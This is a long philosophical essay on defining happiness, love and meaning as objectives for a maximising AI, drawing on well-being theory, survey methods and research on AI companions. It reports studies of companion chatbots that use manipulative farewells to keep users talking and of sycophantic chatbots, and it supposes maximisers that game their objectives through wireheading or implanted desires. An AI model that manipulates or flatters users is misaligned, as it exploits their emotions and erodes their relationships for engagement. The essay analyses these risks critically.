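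Looking inward more carefully is unlikely to settle the dispute. Broi, in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, points out that some philosophers report a "positive buzz" in all their pleasures, while others treat the absence of such a feeling as a fact that a good theory must explain. Failing to isolate a feeling also doesn't show that it isn't there. The flavour of a strawberry is partly smell, but people cannot separate the smell from the taste by attending to it. Those who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to notice first that food has lost its flavour.

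A maximiser would do different things under the two theories. If pleasure is a felt quality, the maximiser would have to find out what causes that quality and produce as much of it as possible. If pleasure is any sensation that a person wants for its own sake, the maximiser could pick a sensation that is easy to produce, such as the hum of a refrigerator, and make people want it for its own sake.

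### An emotional condition

Haybron's definition covers states ranging from joy and sadness to vitality, confidence and calm, but not pleasures that do not affect a person's mood, such as that of eating a cracker. It also includes how a person is disposed to feel. A depressed man who laughs at a party is still depressed because he will soon slide back, just as someone with a bad heart is unhealthy even on days without symptoms. Several philosophers who otherwise like the view reject this part of it.

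Haybron's definition of happiness includes a person's emotional disposition, which helps anyone writing an objective because a system couldn't satisfy it just by giving a depressed person an hour of artificial pleasure. But the highest score would go to someone who stays serene whatever happens, even at their own child's funeral. A person's emotional condition is ordinarily a fairly good sign of how things are going for them, but it would stop being one if a machine could set it directly.

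### Satisfaction with one's life

Life satisfaction covers a whole life, not just a sum of moments, and lets each person apply their own standards. Sumner wanted a theory on which "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative".

People may not have a settled view of how satisfied they are with their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that they make these judgements on the spot, influenced by things like the weather or finding a dime, though psychologists dispute how much this matters. A deeper difficulty is that most people care about several things and have no obvious way to add them up, so they might reasonably rate the same life a four or a seven. They must also decide how good a life has to be to satisfy them. A man with cancer may be more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he has come to value gratitude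 and fortitude, and still believe that he is worse off.

Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that satisfaction, taken as an account of well-being and not just of a state of mind, is a desire theory. The reason for identifying well-being with satisfaction is that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. But to judge how my life is going overall, I have to compare it with how I want it to go overall, and a global desire theory counts exactly those wants. Plant also answers the objection that the theories differ because satisfaction is in the mind whereas desires come true in the world. For example, if somebody wants cheese on the moon and never learns that a rocket has delivered some, their desire comes true but they are no more satisfied. Plant replies that each theory has versions that depend only on the person's mind and versions that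 also depend on the world. Some desire theorists count only what people believe they have got, and Sumner discounts satisfaction that rests on false information.

The argument works if "satisfied" means "judges that life is going well". It does not work for the man with cancer, who is satisfied in the sense that he finds his life acceptable. Plant would exclude that sense, but survey respondents may use it when they answer.

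If the two theories are the same, the problem of implanted desires from the last section also applies to satisfaction. Plant also describes a way to maximise satisfaction that needs no technology. If my life goes as well as I judge it to be going, I can make it go perfectly by deciding that it is, even for an irrelevant reason such as two being a prime number. A maximiser could persuade everyone to do the same. The theory also implies that nothing can be good or bad for a dog, since a dog presumably makes no judgement about its life as a whole.

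### The instruments

Researchers measure feelings most directly by *experience sampling*, in which a phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel. A less demanding alternative, the Day Reconstruction Method, asks people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. This takes about 40 minutes, whereas a single question about life satisfaction takes 30 seconds or less, which is one reason researchers use life satisfaction most.

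Diener's Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35. On the psychologist Hadley Cantril's ladder, people choose the step that matches their life, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for the best. They do not have to say whether they are satisfied, so they do not have to decide what is good enough. But they define the best and worst lives themselves, so someone who can imagine a wonderful life may choose a lower step than an equally fortunate neighbour with less imagination.

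Self-reports carry information about happiness, since they correlate with what friends say, smiling, health and longevity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a batch of cheap thermometers, which can show that Minnesota is colder than Florida even if every reading is wrong. Similarly, surveys may show that unemployed people are less happy than employed people without showing whether either group is happy. Comparing groups this way fails if their answers are biased differently, as may happen with the French and the Americans if the French describe the same level of happiness less positively.

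### Money and happiness

Research on income and happiness produces different findings depending on how happiness is defined and measured. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. People rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes or no to questions about the previous day, including whether they had felt happy, smiled frequently or worried a lot. Ladder ratings rose with income across the whole range, but feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year, the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

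In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used experience sampling instead. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feelings rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. The slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it, with no sign of a plateau. The sample was not representative, though its incomes closely matched the census.

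Kahneman and Killingsworth then looked for an explanation together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) conclude in *Income and emotional well-being* that the Gallup questions did not distinguish between degrees of happiness. Among high earners, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum, so it could rise only a little. The paper compares the questions, which measured unhappiness, to a memory test that measures dementia rather than intelligence because most healthy people get full marks.

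When Killingsworth and colleagues divided his data by how happy people were, the plateau in happiness reappeared among the least happy 15 to 20%. For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. For people in the middle, happiness kept rising steadily with income, and for those near the top it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggest that money relieves many of the miseries of poverty but does little for heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression.

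Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the $100,000 threshold came from the earlier study, adjusted for inflation, instead of being estimated from the new data. The analysis also fitted separate lines on each side of the threshold, which lets happiness jump there, and a jump among the unhappiest people makes little sense under the proposed explanation. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey in which income did not predict daily happiness at all, and a German survey with a similar result.

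The effects of income are small in any case. In the experience-sampling data, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache. All these studies compare different people, so none shows how giving poorer people more money would affect their happiness.

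The yes-or-no questions therefore account for much of the contrast between feelings, which levelled off as income rose, and life evaluation, which kept rising. Income was still more strongly correlated with people's evaluations of their lives than with their feelings. In Killingsworth's data, it correlated at 0.17 with satisfaction and 0.09 with feelings, and in a worldwide Gallup sample, it correlated at 0.44 with life evaluation and 0.17 with positive feelings. A system that maximised ladder ratings would probably give more priority to raising incomes than one that maximised feelings. A system that maximised scores on the Gallup questions about feelings would gain nothing by improving the life of anyone who already gave the best answer to all of them.

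### Whether the averages mean anything

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) challenge the assumption, made in most of this research, that people's happiness ratings can be averaged. The answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" have an order, but the order does not fix the distances between them, and an average depends on those distances.

Suppose two groups answer a question about how happy they are by choosing one of three answers. Everyone in group one chooses the middle answer, while half of group two chooses the lowest and half the highest. The scores a researcher assigns to the three answers determine which group is happier on average.

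| Scores for the three answers | Average, group one | Average, group two | Happier on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | Group two |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | Group one |

All three scorings preserve the order of the answers, and the answers give no reason to prefer one scoring over the others. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, so a group that does better at every step of the scale could still have lower average happiness. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage and disability, and found that they could reverse the standard results by rescaling happiness in ways they considered plausible. The rescalings typically assume that a few people are far happier, or far unhappier, than the survey categories show.

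One reply is to compare medians, since stretching a scale does not change which person is in the middle. This works for many findings but not for the example above, where half of group two is at each end and the median could be anywhere in between. Another reply is to look for evidence about the distances. *Happy Times* (Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, 2023) uses response times, assuming that people answer faster when they are further from the boundary between two answers. Some of the usual statistical assumptions failed the paper's tests, but the conventional conclusions mostly held.

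Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, accept that people's ratings of their feelings refer to no objective scale, and test whether they predict behaviour anyway. In about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades, the lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was roughly linear. A single rating also predicted behaviour better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

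This is good evidence that people use the numbers consistently. It does not quite answer Bond and Lang, because a straight line between ratings and departures shows equal steps of happiness only if the chance of leaving rises in equal steps as happiness falls. That may not matter for most research, but a maximiser faces exactly the choice in the table. Whether it makes everyone moderately happy, or half of them ecstatic and the other half miserable, depends on the distances between these levels of happiness. The programmer has to supply those distances, including distances beyond the top of the scale, where nobody has ever given an answer.

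### Levers and electrodes

Some evidence about extreme happiness, or what looks like it, comes from stimulating the brain directly. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains. In later experiments some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for stimulation, and some starved.

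A few people have behaved similarly. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a patient known as B-19 a button connected to electrodes in his brain, in an experiment that aimed to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

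The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks many of these animals and patients had not found overwhelming pleasure. He distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it, and has shown that the two depend on partly different brain systems. Rats show liking by licking their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and they gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside it, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus makes rats eat greedily but doesn't make them lick their lips more.

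Berridge interprets the human cases the same way. Heath described B-19 as euphoric, but Berridge reads the patient's recorded remarks as mostly about sexual arousal and the urge to press again. Portenoy's patient felt erotic sensations, often mixed with anxiety. Lip-licking is itself a proxy for pleasure, and Berridge does not claim that it shows what a rat consciously feels. Still, the experiments make it hard to treat repeated lever-pressing as proof of happiness. A system that learned what people enjoy from what they cannot stop doing might make people act compulsively while giving them very little pleasure.

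Attitude theorists need to explain why such cases do not count as intense pleasure, since the patients plainly wanted the stimulation. Heathwood can reply that by "desire" he means being in favour of something, not feeling driven to get it. The reply seems fair, but a programmer who adopts his definition cannot then infer what people desire from how they behave.

Brain stimulation that produced liking would be a better candidate for the highest-scoring state. Berridge's group has found hedonic hotspots, like those in Muehlhauser and Helm's example, in rats' brains. Opioid drugs delivered to one of these hotspots, which is about a cubic millimetre in size, increase lip-licking.

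### Matter arranged for pleasure

The trillions of tiny minds in Muehlhauser and Helm's example would produce pleasure without any people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the more general word *hedonium* for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonium would presumably not resemble a human brain, which uses most of its resources for tasks like walking and remembering names. A system maximising total pleasure would convert every planet and star it could reach into hedonium.

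Most people find the prospect of a galaxy of hedonium appalling. A committed hedonist can reply that such a world would lose nothing. On this view, friendship, music and discovery were valuable because of how they felt, and a galaxy of hedonium contains more of that feeling than all of human history. Neil Sinhababu's *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism* would support this reply. It argues that anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good, but that we should distrust moral intuitions, which would include horror at hedonium, because they conflict so much between people and cultures.

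The argument relies heavily on introspection. Broi gives reasons to doubt that introspection can reveal even what pleasure is, and it would have to be more reliable than that to show that pleasure is good and that nothing else is. Someone who is fairly sure of hedonism could also avoid staking everything on it. Bostrom suggests keeping our own galaxy for people and letting the machine use the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, for hedonium. A hedonist would then give up only a tiny fraction of the total.

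Hedonists have another reason for caution, which doesn't depend on anyone else's values. The machine needs a physical description of pleasure, and if that description is wrong, the machine could fill the universe with matter that feels nothing. By hedonist standards, that would be as bad as an empty universe, and worse than the present one if lives now contain more pleasure than pain.

### Physical theories of pleasure

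Broi proposes that philosophers stop comparing their pleasures and ask whether pleasure is a *natural kind*, a category that exists regardless of how people classify things. Water is one example, and people could recognise it long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. If pleasure is also a natural kind, scientists might discover a definition that reflecting on the word would never produce. If it turns out to be several different things under one name, there will be no single quantity for a machine to maximise.

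The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Michael Edward Johnson's *symmetry theory of valence*, from *Principia Qualia* (2016), where "valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Johnson assumes that every conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and conjectures that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. If he is right, anyone who could calculate the object could calculate how pleasant the experience was, whether it belonged to a person, an octopus or a computer.

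No one can yet calculate this symmetry, because neuroscientists have no agreed method for deriving a mathematical object of this kind from a brain. The best-known candidate, integrated information theory, is disputed. Johnson's collaborators at the Qualia Research Institute have suggested measuring the harmony between different patterns of brain activity instead. They point to reports of intense bliss in deep meditation, when experience seems to become simple and uniform. These reports fit the theory, but they also fit the idea that meditation simply calms people down. The institute has published most of this work itself, and no experiment has shown that symmetry predicts pleasure better than rival explanations do.

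In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli (2013) instead propose that an experience is pleasant when a mind's predictions are improving and unpleasant when they are getting worse. The rate of change determines how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. Their theory connects more easily with mainstream neuroscience, though it too is a model and not an established law.

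The two theories may agree about a person relaxing in a warm bath, but a machine that maximised happiness would build a different universe under each. Under Johnson's theory, it would look for the most symmetrical experience it could make, perhaps one with almost no content, and repeat it everywhere. Under Joffily and Coricelli's, it would need minds whose predictions never stop improving, and might give each of them an endless series of easy puzzles.

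## Defining love

A definition of love has to account for its object, a problem that did not arise for happiness. A person can feel cheerful about nothing in particular but cannot love without loving someone or something. Under an objective list theory that includes friendship, the programmer needs to define love even if love makes nobody happier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) concentrates on love for particular people, such as a spouse, a child or a friend, and sets aside love of things like chocolate or skiing. Philosophers who try to define this kind of love have to explain why the beloved is not *fungible*. Something is fungible if it can be replaced without loss, as one banknote can by another. Suppose that while a woman sleeps, a machine replaces her husband with a perfect duplicate, who has the same body and character and seems to remember their wedding.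 She never finds out. Most people would say that she has lost someone, and a good account of love should explain what she has lost.

### Union and concern

On the *union* view, people in love form a "we", or want to. The philosopher Roger Scruton thought love begins when two people no longer distinguish between their interests. Robert Nozick required only that each person want to form a "we" and want the other to want it too. He also thought couples pool their well-being and give up some of their right to decide things alone. For example, one of them may leave an interesting article for the other to read, because it is enough that one of them reads it.

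If a union consists only of shared interests and concerns, the duplicate husband belongs to it as much as the original did, because he has the same ones. A union theorist has to add that the woman and her first husband built the "we" together over time. Critics object that the union view also leaves no room for sacrifice, since I cannot give up my interests for yours if yours are already mine. Marilyn Friedman's version avoids this by treating a couple as a federation of two people who often act together but remain separate. This change would matter a good deal if love were being maximised, because a maximiser could satisfy Scruton's version by editing two people until they wanted all the same things.

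Other philosophers identify love with *robust concern*, caring about someone for their own sake. Harry Frankfurt wrote that love "is neither affective nor cognitive. It is volitional." On this view, a mother may be furious with her son and think poorly of him, but she loves him if his good reliably shapes what she wants and does.

Whether robust concern extends to the duplicate depends on the reason for the concern. Gabriele Taylor thought that lovers want to benefit someone because of certain characteristics, and the duplicate has them all. Frankfurt's lover is concerned for one individual whatever his qualities, so she would object if the machine harmed her husband. But suppose the machine has given him a splendid new life on another continent. Her concern for him is satisfied, yet she has still lost him. Monique Wonderly's addition to the theory helps explain this loss. She argues that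 in romantic love the other person must also be important *to the lover*, through an attachment that the person's flourishing elsewhere does not satisfy.

Kyla Ebels-Duggan objects instead that a lover whose whole aim is someone's well-being might work out what would be good for that person and bring it about against their wishes, which is disrespectful. Such a lover behaves like a maximiser whose objective is one person's well-being. Defenders of robust concern reply that a person's well-being normally includes running their own life, although some think that overruling a loved one is occasionally justified.

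### Value, shared history and emotion

David Velleman thinks love is a response to the beloved's value as a person. He follows Immanuel Kant in distinguishing price from dignity. We can exchange things that have a price for others of equal value, but people have dignity, so comparing their value is meaningless. He considers respect the least we owe people because of their dignity, and love an optional further response in which we drop our emotional defences and let the other person affect us.

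On this view, the machine did something serious when it took the husband, because nothing makes up for the loss of a person. But the duplicate is a person too, with the same dignity. Velleman argues that we love one person and not another because the way that person expresses their personhood fits what we happen to respond to, and the duplicate would fit equally well. So the woman has no more reason to want her first husband back than to keep the second.

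Niko Kolodny answers more directly that a relationship, including the history two people share, justifies love. Parents love their daughter because she is their daughter, and do not replace her when they meet a more charming child. The duplicate has no history with the woman, whatever he seems to remember, so he is a stranger. If she lives with him for twenty years, she will have a relationship with him as well, and a reason to love them both. Kolodny's view handles the duplicate best, but it has more trouble with people who fall in love before they have any relationship to value.

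Some philosophers call love an emotion, but it is hard to treat as a single emotion like fear, because it can involve delight one day and exasperation the next. Amélie Rorty instead identified love by its "characteristic narrative history", in which each person keeps changing in response to the other. Annette Baier described it as emotional interdependence. For example, lovers may laugh tenderly at each other's embarrassment, where a stranger's laughter would be cruel. The duplicate took no part in that history, so these views exclude him too. However, they leave it unclear which patterns of emotion amount to love and when a pattern has ended. Someone with severe depression may lose their usual feelings for their family for months, but few of us would say their love had stopped.

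Bagley argues in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* that each of the main theories of love explains only some of what a complete theory should. He concludes that love always means valuing someone as a particular individual, but that people do this in several ways, which correspond to several kinds of love. If he is right, a programmer who wants a system to maximise love needs more than one definition, and a way to compare a world with more of one kind of love to a world with more of another.

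### What a mental state leaves out

The accounts that deal best with the duplicate rely on the past, so an optimiser that scores only the present state of the world cannot apply them. The woman feels the same beside either man, and the two men are physically identical, so the score would be the same with either one. The programmer could write a function that scores whole histories instead, but the system would then need reliable records of who everyone is and a figure for how much the history is worth. If that figure is too low and the husband dies, the system might supply a duplicate to spare his widow the grief.

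Nozick described the general difficulty in 1974, when he wrote that love does not transfer to someone else with the same characteristics, or even to someone who "scores" higher on them.

People also want to be loved freely. A husband who stays because his father-in-law has threatened him may act like a loving husband, but his wife would be upset to learn the reason. Frankfurt thought that people cannot start or stop loving at will, and nobody decides to love their newborn baby, so freedom here can't simply mean choice. A more plausible requirement is that the love grow out of the lover's own character and experience of the other person, without a third party having arranged it. The system would need information about the past to check this requirement too.

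Philip Pettit has pointed out that love and friendship also depend on what people would do in other circumstances, as well as on what they actually do. He calls them *robustly demanding goods*. If you drive me to hospital, you are my friend only if you would still have helped had it been raining, or had you been in the mood for something else. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen adores Jack, but she has always intended to love a man named Ernest and believes that is his name. Jack is alarmed because she might stop adoring him if she learned his real name.

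Philosophers disagree about how many other circumstances count. Neil Delaney observes that you want your lover to keep loving you if you become a schmuck, but you also want a lover who would never love a schmuck. Somebody writing an objective would have to say which changes in a person love should survive.

A machine that could scan a brain completely might predict what the person would do in other circumstances, so Pettit's requirement could in principle be checked. But the person's present feelings are not enough to check it. Gwendolen might feel exactly the same whether or not her love depended on the name, and she might not know whether it did until she heard the truth.

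### Love scales and loneliness scales

Psychologists have measured love for decades, mostly with questionnaires. In 1986 Robert Sternberg proposed that love has three components: intimacy, passion and commitment. He called intimacy alone "liking", passion alone "infatuation" and commitment alone "empty love". His Triangular Love Scale has 45 statements, 15 for each component. People fill in their partner's name and rate each statement from 1 to 9. The Passionate Love Scale, which Elaine Hatfield and Susan Sprecher published in the same year, has 30 statements about longing, including some about obsessive thoughts and about despair if the other person left.

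These scales can distinguish a new romance from a long marriage, and both from an acquaintance. But each questionnaire records only one person's view of the relationship. Someone in love with a con artist can get the highest score, and the woman in the example would give the same answers before and after the machine replaced her husband.

The scales can be used even when the partner is not human. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) took statements from a satisfaction index for couples and used an AI companion's name in place of the partner's. Respondents could then rate how far they had "a warm and comfortable relationship" with a chatbot.

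Most research on AI companions measures loneliness instead of love. The three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Psychologists usually define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. A machine could therefore reduce it by helping people find friends or by removing their wish for any. People who are content alone can score as low on loneliness as people surrounded by those they love.

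### Drugs and partners made to order

Someone with the highest possible score on the Passionate Love Scale would think obsessively about another person and despair if that person left. A system that maximised this score would try to keep everyone in this state permanently, even though many people would not want it to last.

The obvious way to maximise love is with a drug. At the end of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Demetrius marries Helena while still under the influence of a magic flower. Animal research has made such a drug less fanciful. In the 1990s researchers infused the hormone oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and the voles came to prefer a particular male without having mated with him. No drug is known to make one person love another.

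If there were such a drug, Frankfurt's account would not obviously exclude its effects, since a drug could change what a person cares about as firmly as a courtship does. Kolodny could object that a drugged stranger has no relationship that would justify the love. That objection would not apply to a couple married for thirty years who took the drug together to revive their feelings. Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu have argued that such uses could be reasonable. The programmer therefore can't just forbid drugs. The definition has to distinguish the couple from Demetrius, which is harder because he had courted Helena before the play began.

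A maximiser might find it easier still to manufacture partners. Human couples quarrel, move to different cities and die, whereas a designer could build someone who cared about one person whatever happened. Such a partner would meet Pettit's requirement better than any human spouse. After a few years the couple would also have the real shared history that Kolodny requires.

A manufactured partner's love seems to lack a free response, because somebody built the partner to respond in this way. It is hard to say exactly why that matters, since evolution shaped parents to love their children and no child feels cheated by it. One difference is that evolution did not design a particular mother to order for a particular child. Another is that a manufactured partner with feelings would have a life of its own, which its maker had devoted entirely to someone else's satisfaction. A score that counted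 only how loved the customer feels would leave all of this out.

### AI companions and loneliness

Companies already sell a much weaker product of this kind through apps such as Replika and Character.ai, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about human–AI romance and found that 200 of them, about 6%, were open declarations of love and contentment, including one from a user "deeply in love" with an AI husband.

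Conversations with AI companions relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes on different activities. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about seven points among the 54 people who talked to a chatbot and by about the same among the 46 who talked to another person. It rose by about five points among people who did nothing. The researchers excluded more than half of their 601 recruits, most of them for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people.

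In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about six points on average. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, so that gradual decline is not evidence that the chatbot helped. In a further experiment with 1,381 people, a companion that expressed empathy reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant reduced it by 2.1. Most of the difference was explained by the feeling of being heard, which people can have whether or not anyone is listening.

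Longer trials that compared chatbots with another activity have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one week and after two. PsyPost covered a two-week trial with 296 students in their first term at university, some of whom only wrote a sentence about their day each evening, under the headline *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

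*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials to last a month. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and the researchers warn that both changes could be due to holidays or the time of year.

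The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended up a little less lonely than those who used text, and people given personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything. These differences were no more than 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Participants who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users with similar starting scores. But they chose how long to talk, so heavy use may be a result of feeling worse during the month as easily as a cause.

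*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar association over a longer period. In a second survey about a year after the first, Character.AI users who had kept up the companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. This study was also observational, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

### Flattery and farewells

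Relationships can also suffer by comparison with a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 Americans in a sample that matched the census. Most of them discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Some had a chatbot that affirmed their views, some a neutral one, and some one that challenged them, while the rest had none. Those with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world company at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people.

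The drop in satisfaction seems to come from how well the chatbot compared with friends and family. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 for users of the flattering one. The effect is small, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which flattery was likely to do harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) notes that the main results compare one chatbot with another, although the study included people without one. These results therefore show the effect of flattery, but not whether people would have been more satisfied without a chatbot.

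When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot, most often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. A system that learned what love is from choices like these would learn to flatter people.

Some companion apps also use manipulation to keep users from leaving, which would worry a user's friends. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye, using a language model to play the users and collecting 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed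 for well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 adults who had just finished a 15-minute chat. On average, people sent 0.23 more messages after an ordinary goodbye and 3.60 after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot held something back, and anger did when it was clingy or controlling, since people wrote back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Companies have a commercial reason to keep users talking, and measuring affection by time spent together would wrongly include the angry replies.

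### Whether it could be love

Many users describe these relationships as good for them. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said their AI partner had improved their well-being. One became better at taking her medication. Another gave up both medication and therapy because he felt his companion had helped him enough, though it is unclear whether that was wise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. It also cites a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than those who did not. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in such relationships, suggests that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user brings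 to it, which would help explain why the findings conflict.

Whether a relationship with a chatbot counts as love depends on the account of love. Union theorists such as Scruton require two people who share their concerns, and Baier requires two who respond to each other's feelings. A chatbot has no fears of its own to confide, and it never has to give up something it would rather do in order to help someone. Ruan and colleagues review similar objections from other researchers.

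Frankfurt's account is broader because it does not require love to be mutual. People love newborn babies and the dead, for example. A user who cares about a companion for its own sake may love it, even if the companion is not the sort of thing that can benefit. His account also places love in the will instead of the feelings, so a machine without feelings might still be able to love. But it would have to be reliably motivated by the user's good, and users have reason to doubt this of an app that pleads with them not to log off.

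Users also seem to love their companions as individuals. Ruan and colleagues cite a newspaper report about a woman in love with ChatGPT, whose companion lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, or roughly once a week. Each time, she grieved and cried with her friends as if after a breakup. The model still had the same manner and abilities and would have talked to her for as long as she liked, but she did not accept it as a replacement because it no longer had their history.

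## Defining meaning in life

A definition of love would not fully define meaning in life. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) point out in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* that most people who explain what makes their lives meaningful mention family and friends. But a scientist who lives alone and sees few people can also have a meaningful life, so a programmer trying to define meaning needs to know what the scientist has in common with a devoted parent.

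Meaning *in* life is about one person's life, while the meaning *of* life is about humanity as a whole, for instance whether God created people for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports that most analytic philosophers now focus on meaning in life. Only this kind of meaning matters for writing a machine's objective, because no machine can change why humanity exists.

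Most of these philosophers agree that meaning in life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and differs from both happiness and moral goodness. Someone in Nozick's experience machine may be very happy, but few people would call that life meaningful. Becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a life without making the dancer a better person. A life may also gain meaning after it ends, as Van Gogh's arguably did when the public came to admire his paintings. Some philosophers think a life can also have negative meaning, because cruelty and destruction subtract from its meaning. Philosophers do not agree on what all these examples have in common.

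### Sisyphus and the gods

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time he reaches the top it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life*, Richard Taylor (1967) took this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence and asked what change would give it meaning. Replacing the stone with a pebble would make the work lighter, but still nothing would come of it. If Sisyphus pushed up a different stone each time, though, and the stones became part of a beautiful, lasting temple, his labour would have a point.

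Taylor then left the stone as it was and supposed instead that the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him long to roll stones, so that as soon as he gets one to the top he is restless to start again. They have given him exactly what he wants "by making him want precisely what they inflict on him". A system that had to raise people's sense of meaning might do the same if people were easier to change than their circumstances.

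At first Taylor concluded that the drug gives Sisyphus's existence no meaning, although Sisyphus thinks he has gone to heaven. He changed his mind after reconsidering the temple. Once it is finished, Sisyphus can only admire it for eternity, which Taylor thought would be "infinite boredom". Human achievements do not last anyway. Families build houses that later fall into ruin, but while they are building they have no need to ask what the point is. Taylor decided that what counts is having something to do and the will to do it, and that the drugged Sisyphus therefore has the only kind of meaning worth wanting.

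This makes him a *subjectivist* about meaning, as desire theorists are about well-being. Frankfurt, whose account of love appeared in the last section, held that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person loves or cares about something. His view also implies that the drug makes Sisyphus's life meaningful. Subjectivism explains why meaning motivates people, since a project they don't care about would not. But it also implies that a person could find meaning in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, if they cared about doing so.

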